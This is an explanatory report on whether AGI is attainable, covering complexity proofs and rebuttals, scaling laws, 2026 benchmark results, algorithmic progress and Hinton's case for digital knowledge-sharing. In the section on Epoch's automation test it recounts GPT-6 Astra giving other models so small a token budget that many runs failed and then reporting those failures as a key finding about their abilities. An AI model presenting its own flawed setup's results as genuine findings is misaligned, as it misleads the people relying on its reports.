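In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The proof uses the same letter for two different things. Dr. Ingenia has to learn from human behaviour, but in step 2, M has to learn from whatever strings and labels an example of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. A method might do very well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. It would then solve her problem without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

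Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, chess players choose moves that the rules allow, and the scenes people look at are made of objects, which are made of parts. To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that nobody can learn to classify these photographs, but a convolutional network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the pixels.

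The general mistake is to infer that one case of a problem is hard because the problem as a whole is. For example, choosing which variables to make true so that a logical formula is true is an NP-hard problem, but there is a fast method if the formula is a list of conditions with at most two variables each, such as "Ann or Bob is coming". A solver can exploit regularities like this one. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that a solver can also settle for an approximation or find a way round the problem. To establish their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

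The gap also undermines their claim to have found a lower limit on the real difficulty. They argue that perfect data and a low standard make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. But the theorem also requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, which may make her job much harder than a real engineer's. The proof does establish that some rules are easy to follow yet infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

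Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and a reason to think that the biases of a suitable learner wouldn't help. Another idea is to look for human behaviour that is hard to learn. A patient person could calculate a cryptographic hash by hand, scrambling a message by a fixed procedure designed to hide any pattern. A machine that saw only the messages and the results would never learn to predict the next result. Guerzhoy replies that people need pencil and paper for such work, so the data could include the intermediate steps, and that the machine could learn from code for the procedure, which probably already exists. It also seems relevant that a person who saw only the messages and the results would do no better than the machine.

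Even a repaired theorem would only describe how difficulty grows with the complexity of situations. It would not establish the complexity at which the difficulty becomes prohibitive, and human situations, whose complexity is finite, might fall below it. Van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard, and their claim that existing systems fail it is hard to believe. Suppose the situation is a page of text and the behaviour is the next word. If 100 words out of 50,000 would be natural there, a random choice would be natural 0.2 per cent of the time, while language models pick a natural word almost every time. Careful tests may keep exposing errors that people wouldn't make, as van Rooij and colleagues answer, but a system can make many such errors and still do far better than chance.

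Hirahara's later work with Nanashima gives another reason not to conclude much from worst-case hardness. They proved that a fast form of universal inductive inference, a relative of the prediction method inside AIXI, is feasible if NP problems are easy on average. A problem can be easy on average even if some instances of it are very hard. No one knows whether NP problems are easy on average, and cryptographers hope they are not.

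### Computationalists who do not expect AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have answered Guerzhoy in print. He notes that van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only data a fast program could generate. If brains compute quickly, human behaviour meets this condition, but so do endless kinds of gibberish that no person would produce, so the theorem still covers much more than human behaviour. In 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest restated the result in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, but the main text of their article does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They still hold that AI systems cannot realistically approximate human cognition in a reliable way across all domains.

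Van Rooij and colleagues' proof fails, but their wider position, which people often overlook, still stands. They accept computationalism, at least as a working tool, but reject what they call makeism, the view that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. They quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". For them, the theory of computation is mainly useful for testing ideas about the mind. For example, if a theory of reasoning implies that people solve an intractable problem every time they draw a conclusion, psychologists have to revise it, because no brain could work that way.

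They also deny that a model explains behaviour just because it predicts it. Radboud University reports that they compare such models to tide tables, which people used long before anyone understood what caused the tides. The comparison is good, but it weakens their case on AGI. A sailor can rely on a tide table without a theory of gravity, and a machine could match people at every cognitive task without teaching us anything about how people do it.

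### What evolution's search shows

At least one search for human intelligence has succeeded. Chalmers turns this into a second argument for AI:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers thinks that people should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have foresight and intelligence and evolution started with neither. He recognises that one could dispute premise 2 by arguing that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat.

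Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against the claim that human-level language is out of reach for computational reasons. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, then either P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved quickly, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt the usual assumption that P ≠ NP before believing in such a coincidence.

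Intractability describes how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Evolution produced human intelligence only once, at one size, using a planet's resources over hundreds of millions of years, so its success doesn't show how fast the required computation grows. That computation may have been enormous without growing exponentially, and it may still be more than engineers can supply.

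Rough estimates of the computation needed to simulate the evolution of human intelligence differ by about ten orders of magnitude. Perhaps 10^19 insects are alive at any time, with about 100,000 neurons each. Simulating that many neurons for the 600 million years or so that nervous systems have existed, at 1,000 operations per neuron per second, would take about 2 × 10^43 operations. But most of those insects contributed nothing to human intelligence. If we count only our own ancestors over the last six million years, and assume 100,000 of them at a time with 50 billion neurons each, the figure falls to about 10^33. That is surely too low, because it starts from an ape that was already clever. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. For comparison, the largest training runs of 2025 used a few times 10^26 operations.

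We also can't tell how lucky evolution was. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, the people on that planet would find that evolution had succeeded there, just as we do. Crows and octopuses evolved to be good at solving problems independently of our ancestors and of each other, which suggests that the early steps toward intelligence, at least, don't require extraordinary luck. We have no similar evidence about the last steps, which only our lineage has completed.

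Engineers can search for general intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Natural selection gets very little information from each life, mainly how many offspring the creature left, whereas gradient descent uses each batch of examples to work out a correction for every weight in the network. What evolution found is also fairly compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, and that includes every inherited bias for learning a language or recognising a face as well as the instructions for the rest of the body. The rest of an adult's abilities come from growing up among other people. Engineers can draw on a version of that too, by training machines on the immense written record of what people have already worked out.

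## What more data and computing power have produced

No theorem settles whether enough computation would produce general intelligence, so the claim that it would is an empirical hypothesis. Many researchers hold a version called the scaling hypothesis, that larger networks, more data and more computing power will lead to general intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) qualifies this with "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". If those refinements can be large, a supporter could credit almost any success to scale.

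### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In seventy years of AI research, he saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook them. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by examining some 200 million positions a second.

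Sutton's history is good evidence about where researchers should put their effort. It is weaker evidence that enough computation would produce general intelligence, because it covers only problems that machines eventually solved.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve with size, and found that their prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more accurate curve in 2022:

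L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its error is −ln p, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6.
- N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large network with infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
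- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra error that comes from having finite text.

Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. Each row below has ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens as the row above it, so it needs 100 times as much computation.

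| Weights | Tokens | Operations | A/N^α | B/D^β | Error L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 |

With each hundredfold increase in computation, the error falls by about half as much as it did the time before, first by 0.45, then by 0.22, then by 0.11. Adding weights alone would not help for long. With 2 trillion tokens of text, even an infinitely large network would have an error of 1.84, which is higher than the error in the last row.

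These curves summarise experiments and can mislead outside the range tested. Kaplan's team advised developers to increase the amount of training text much more slowly than the size of the network, whereas Hoffmann's found that the two should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference partly to the small networks that Kaplan's team used.

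### From prediction error to ability

We can't tell from a lower prediction error which abilities a model has gained. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns arithmetic, and so raises the probability it gives these tokens from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, cuts its average error by only about 0.0005, which is too little to notice in the curve. A model could cut its error by 0.1 just by getting better at guessing stock phrases and place names.

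A model's abilities can improve suddenly even as its predictions improve more slowly. If a task has fifty steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent of the time. The flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that progress in AI is about to stop, though there is also little reason to expect progress to reach general intelligence just because the curve is smooth.

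Researchers therefore have to measure abilities directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on one scale and relates a model's score to its training computation, with each tenfold increase adding about the same number of points. The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar index.

### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and compares Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed.

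Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating office work. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems as if they belonged to one. For example, OpenAI had just announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had generated it.

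The proposed tests are so different that a system could easily pass one and fail another. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra can't do without a body. That failure wouldn't count against it if AGI is defined by cognitive tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the scaling hypothesis, prefers a list of ten very different tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage. They would regard success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

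Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of raising his standard for AGI. He had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which compares machines with a well-educated adult, but several of his ten tasks seem to Forrester more like tests of superintelligence. That seems fair about the harder tasks. But nobody can check Huang's claim without a definition. Under the one used here, a single common kind of cognitive work that people can do and Astra can't would refute it.

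### What ARC-AGI-3 measured

The best evidence for Brockman's view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the controls and the goal, and then plan how to reach the goal. The non-profit ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

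ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software also kept the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed it when it grew too long. The reasoning-effort settings control how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
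|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model had the same weights in both columns, so the gap can't come from more training. Extra computation during the games didn't close it. Astra scored 34 points less at maximum effort in the standard setup than at the lowest effort setting when the software kept its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning also roughly halved the number of tokens on the games that both setups solved, presumably because the model didn't have to work things out again.

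A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second setup seems the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should succeed in the standard setup too. Either way, a large part of Astra's performance depended on how engineers arranged its memory. Their arrangement contained no knowledge of the games, so it is the kind of general method that Sutton recommends. Astra's performance also depended on what it had learned in training, because keeping earlier reasoning helps only if that reasoning is useful.

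With its reasoning kept and effort at the maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Its staff also saw Astra write notes in its own symbolic shorthand, including rules for how objects moved and ordered lists of planned moves. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum, quotes him calling this "extraordinarily vindicating". He may be right about the need for symbols, but he had wanted researchers to supply them. Here a trained network came up with its own, which seems to support Sutton at least as much.

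ARC Prize wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the benchmark measures only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. The baseline is also an ordinary player, not an expert. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, Astra wins 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 per cent at the hardest, where top players win an estimated 85 per cent.

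### Work that an employer would accept

Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer, proposed testing machines on the jobs people are paid to do. In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help.

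The graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't put the models 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier criteria. The models could suggest promising directions for research, but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Astra, for example, tested other models with a token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

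In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six newer models in November and that none met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of capabilities.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived, but the test was harsher than the headline result suggests. Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, so the remaining tasks were partly ones that models were known to fail. A new employee given one attempt and no feedback might also have fallen short on some of them. The pattern of failures is more informative. In the October round, the models did better when a task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to judge what was worth doing or whether a result made sense.

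Models also have plenty of room to improve on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. The best model scored 12 per cent in the first results, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel published in November (*GDPx*, 2026). They wanted a test that would be hard for the leading models, so we can infer little from the low score about how models compare with people.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" describes the results well, and this unevenness is why a single number can mislead. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index and set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

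### Measuring an unfamiliar kind of mind

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers don't yet have adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces her view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence", which works by mechanisms unlike ours. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study minds that can't explain themselves, such as those of babies and animals.

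Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got his correct answers without doing arithmetic, by reacting to tiny movements that people made as he reached the right number. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

For the sufficiency claim, a machine needn't solve a problem as we do, but it matters a great deal whether it would still solve the problem without the accidental clues. We can't learn that from a score on a familiar kind of test. Mitchell's criticism applies to pessimistic results too. Someone who had seen only Astra's score of 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have concluded that it couldn't learn many of the games, but the obstacle was how the test handled its memory.

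In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a more systematic way to compare AI systems with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test each faculty with several private tasks, so that no model could have seen the answers, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The results would show where a system ranks among people on each faculty. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Until someone fills those gaps, there isn't enough evidence to claim that a system matches people on every faculty.

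### How much of the gain is due to computing power

Models have improved a great deal, but companies changed many things at once. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the causes using data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to the model's training computation, release date and developer.

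A tenfold increase in computation multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would get about 69 per cent right with ten times the computation, and 83 per cent with a hundred times. The best model of the last period used about 5,000 times as much computation as the best model of the first, enough to multiply the odds by 19. Improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, which only doubles the odds. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

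Computing power explained much less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it accounted for only 32 per cent of the differences in score. Even models from the same company differed widely in efficiency, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The frontier models differed so much in computing power that it was bound to account for most of the differences in their scores.

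By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from small networks and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, mainly the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 that relies on attention. The design it replaced needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

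By extrapolating these trends, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and balancing the amount of text with the number of weights, as Hoffmann's team recommended, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they give a gain of about 1,300-fold, which is 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The figures for large models are quite uncertain because the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million weights.

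If they are roughly right, we can't cleanly divide the credit between computing power and human design, because the transformer would have been a modest improvement without huge computers, which would have achieved much less without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them, so progress stalls once computing power stops growing. But it adds that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they were building ever larger models. With fixed computing power, they might have looked for other kinds.

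### Data, reinforcement learning and tools

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent combines computing power with data. Mertens and colleagues calculate training computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training a model on more text also increases its computation figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training datasets at about 2.5-fold a year. Text quality matters too, but there is less agreement about how much. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that better data selection made training up to three times more efficient, but judge them too uncertain to include in their total.

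Neither study measures the contribution of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the result, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research and investment in pre-training (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment together. The newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which presumably means that it passes information through some of its layers more than once. If so, Astra combined greater scale with a change in design, and we can't tell from its results what scale alone would have done.

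Reinforcement learning may also help explain the jaggedness. A program can check a proof or run code, so it can score millions of attempts with little computation, but it can't easily check whether an experiment was worth doing. The models' strengths and weaknesses at Epoch fit this explanation, although they would also fit others, such as a lack of examples of good judgment in the training text.

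People also design the tools and software around a model, which engineers call a harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared many combinations of models and harnesses and found that the choice of model affected scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), however, cites a coding test on which changing the harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 per cent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12 per cent.

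The two findings are compatible if most reasonable harnesses perform similarly but a badly matched one can make a good model perform poorly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding results that support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34 and 54 per cent depending on the harness, whereas the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73 and 78 per cent. But Astra's gap of 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that stronger models can still need a well-designed harness, at least for tasks that require a long memory. Even where the model matters most, its performance reflects everything its developers did in training, so these comparisons don't show that scale matters most.

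### Is scale enough?

The strongest current evidence in favour comes from Mertens and colleagues, who calculate that scaling alone could account for the whole improvement in the best score between 2022 and early 2025. Supporters can add that critics keep naming abilities that scale will not deliver, and later models then acquire them, as happened with efficient exploration in ARC-AGI-3. This record should make us wary of the next such prediction. It doesn't show that no barrier exists, because people stop discussing barriers once models pass them, which leaves the hardest ones.

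On the other side, Bakshi, an attorney in New Delhi, argues that scaling by itself can't produce AGI:

1. General intelligence must satisfy constraints at several levels, which computer science, anthropology, law and economics describe.
2. The constraints at one level do not reduce to those at another.
3. So an advance at one level is not, by itself, an advance at the others.
4. Scaling is an advance at the computational level only.
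5. So scaling by itself cannot produce AGI.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A drought raises the price of bread even though economics doesn't reduce to meteorology. Similarly, training a larger network on text by lawyers, traders and parents might improve its grasp of rules, incentives and people at once, even if no single science could explain the result. However, Bakshi states five predictions that tests could refute, more than Huang offered.

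A more practical objection is that computing power may not grow enough to test the sufficiency claim. Another 5,000-fold increase over the largest training runs of 2025 would bring them past 10^30 operations. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, this would take about six years. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such growth will last. If it doesn't, they expect progress at the frontier to slow considerably, since it would then depend on better methods. The sufficiency claim could then be true but remain untested because nobody could pay for enough computation.

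## The argument that machines pool what they learn

Supporters of this argument think machines would overtake people even if scaling stalled once machines could learn about as well as one capable person, because machines could copy themselves and combine what the copies learned.

Turing (1951) gave an early version of this idea in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and "they would be able to converse with each other to sharpen their wits". But people also sharpen their wits by conversation, so only not dying is clearly an advantage over us. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and did much of the early work on neural networks, has since described a way of sharing knowledge that people lack.

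### Hinton's argument

Hinton set out the argument in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, as CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) records, and he was still making it in 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A digital network's knowledge is in its weights, and any suitable computer can run an exact copy of them.
2. So thousands of identical copies can process different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
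3. Every brain is different, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. People have to teach one another instead, mostly through language, which is slow.
4. Digital networks can learn by backpropagation, which works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analog hardware.
5. So large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than us.

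In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because they average their weight changes.

Geoffrey Hinton calls what brains do "mortal computation". Engineers make digital chips so precisely that every chip gives the same results, and running them this reliably takes a lot of power. A brain, or an analog computer that worked like one, can use the physical quirks of its own parts. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his lecture at Queen's University in Canada, reports that this cuts the number of one-bit operations per multiplication by a factor of about 256, presumably because multiplying two 16-bit numbers digitally takes about 16 × 16 of them. A neuron gets the product directly, since the current through a synapse is the voltage times the conductance. But the learned connection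 strengths then suit only that one brain or computer, so the knowledge is lost when it stops working.

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate a network's gradient. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how much each weight contributed. This requires an exact description of how every unit responds to its inputs, which is available for a digital network but not for analog hardware with unknown quirks. One could instead nudge each weight in turn and see whether the error fell, but a network with a trillion weights would need a trillion trials for a single step. Backpropagation calculates the whole gradient with about twice the work of running the network once.

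This is a good reason to train AI on digital hardware, but a weaker reason to think machines learn better than people. Hinton compares digital learning only with the analog methods researchers have found. Nobody knows exactly how the brain adjusts its synapses, and its method may be better than any of these.

Bengio's second hypothesis, that a machine with human-level learning abilities would surpass people, also relies on pooling. He points out that developers already pool what copies learn when they train large networks on many processors. He also cites federated learning, in which devices such as phones train on their own data and share only their weight changes. He adds that computers can take in far more data than a person. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio credits Hinton with similar arguments.

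Bengio's hypothesis applies only to a machine that learns as well as a person, whereas Hinton thinks pooling has already made chatbots know more than we do. Bengio also acknowledges that evolution has given brains inductive biases that AI systems lack, and that brains run on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips uses around a million.

### How copies combine their changes

The method has four steps, which the copies repeat throughout training:

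1. Every copy starts with exactly the same weights.
2. Each copy processes a different batch of data and calculates its own gradient.
3. The computers exchange the gradients and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, based on the average, so the copies are still identical when the next round begins.

The unit from the beginning of this report multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5. Two copies of it each receive one example. Under the usual rule for reducing the squared error, the change in the weight is a small number, here 0.05, times 2 × input × error.

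| | Input | Correct output | Actual output | Error | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.40 |
| Copy B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.15 |

The average change is +0.275, so the weight in both copies becomes 0.775. Copy A's squared error on its example falls from 4 to 2.10, and copy B's falls from 2.25 to 1.50. Copy B improves more than it would have alone, because training on copy A's example also raises the weight.

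A single network that processed both examples together would make the same change, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients. Pooling in this form therefore spreads one learner's work over many machines, rather than combining what separate copies have learned independently.

In the Queen's lecture, Hinton compares machines that pool what they learn to a thousand students who each take a different one of a university's thousand courses. If the students could keep sharing their weights as they studied, they would all end up knowing the content of every course. The calculation above applies only if they share frequently. If they studied separately for years and averaged their weights only at the end, the result would not be the same as one student taking every course, and it might be much worse.

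### Teaching by imitation

Averaging the weights of two networks with different designs makes no sense, because the millionth weight in one does not correspond to the millionth weight in the other. Engineers can still transfer knowledge between them by distillation, which means training one network (the student) to imitate the outputs of the other (the teacher).

Suppose that the training text reads "She drank a cup of tea". In ordinary training, the only information about the last word is that it was "tea". A teacher network might give "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.05, with tiny probabilities for everything else. The student's training then minimises

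−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + ... + pₙ ln qₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the teacher's probabilities for the possible words and q₁ to qₙ are the student's. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. From one sentence, the student therefore gets information about coffee and water as well as tea.

In Hinton's example, the teacher gives a probability for each of 32,000 possible tokens, and even the tiny probabilities are informative. A network that recognises a BMW will assign a very low probability to a garbage truck and a far lower one to a carrot, so a student that copies these numbers learns something about which things resemble each other.

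Hinton thinks human education works the same way, with a younger brain learning to mimic the outputs of an older one. The comparison explains why people can teach each other even though their brains are wired differently. But a human teacher passes on much less with each word than a teacher network does, because the pupil hears only the word the teacher chose, not the probabilities of all the others. Human teachers also do things that imitation leaves out, such as stating a general rule or finding out what a pupil has misunderstood.

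### How long a trillion bits would take

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. By contrast, he said in a 2026 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. This is a low estimate because it allows only one bit per connection, and computers commonly use 16 bits for each number.

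If a sentence carries 100 bits, conveying a trillion bits takes ten billion sentences. A teacher who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to say them.

Hinton's figures for the overall advantage vary. In June 2025 he called digital networks "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), and at Queen's he spoke of billions. A second Stellar Moments summary, also called *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), reports that in Hobart he compared a billion bits with 100, a factor of ten million. With a trillion bits, the factor would be ten billion. The figures differ mainly because he assumes networks of different sizes.

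His estimate of the human rate, 100 bits in five seconds or 20 bits per second, fits the measurements fairly well. Christophe Coupé and colleagues recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries less information when the previous one makes it easier to predict. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) reports a rate of roughly 39 bits per second in every language. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information.

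Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of many other activities and estimated about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. They counted only the differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The same approach works for perception and memory. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion who solved a cube blindfolded had inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives about 12 bits per second.

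These are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than a strict limit, since the activities in their review range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. They put listening to English at 13 bits per second, a third of Coupé's figure for speech. The difference probably comes largely from how much context each method allows for. Someone who has followed the whole conversation can predict the next syllable much better than someone who knows only the one before it, so hearing it gives them less information.

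| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, as measured by Coupé and colleagues | 39 | 810 years |
| Hinton's sentence every five seconds | 20 | 1,600 years |
| Listening to English (Zheng and Meister) | 13 | 2,400 years |
| Human behaviour in general (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 3,200 years |
| Home Wi-Fi at 100 megabits per second | 100 million | 2.8 hours |

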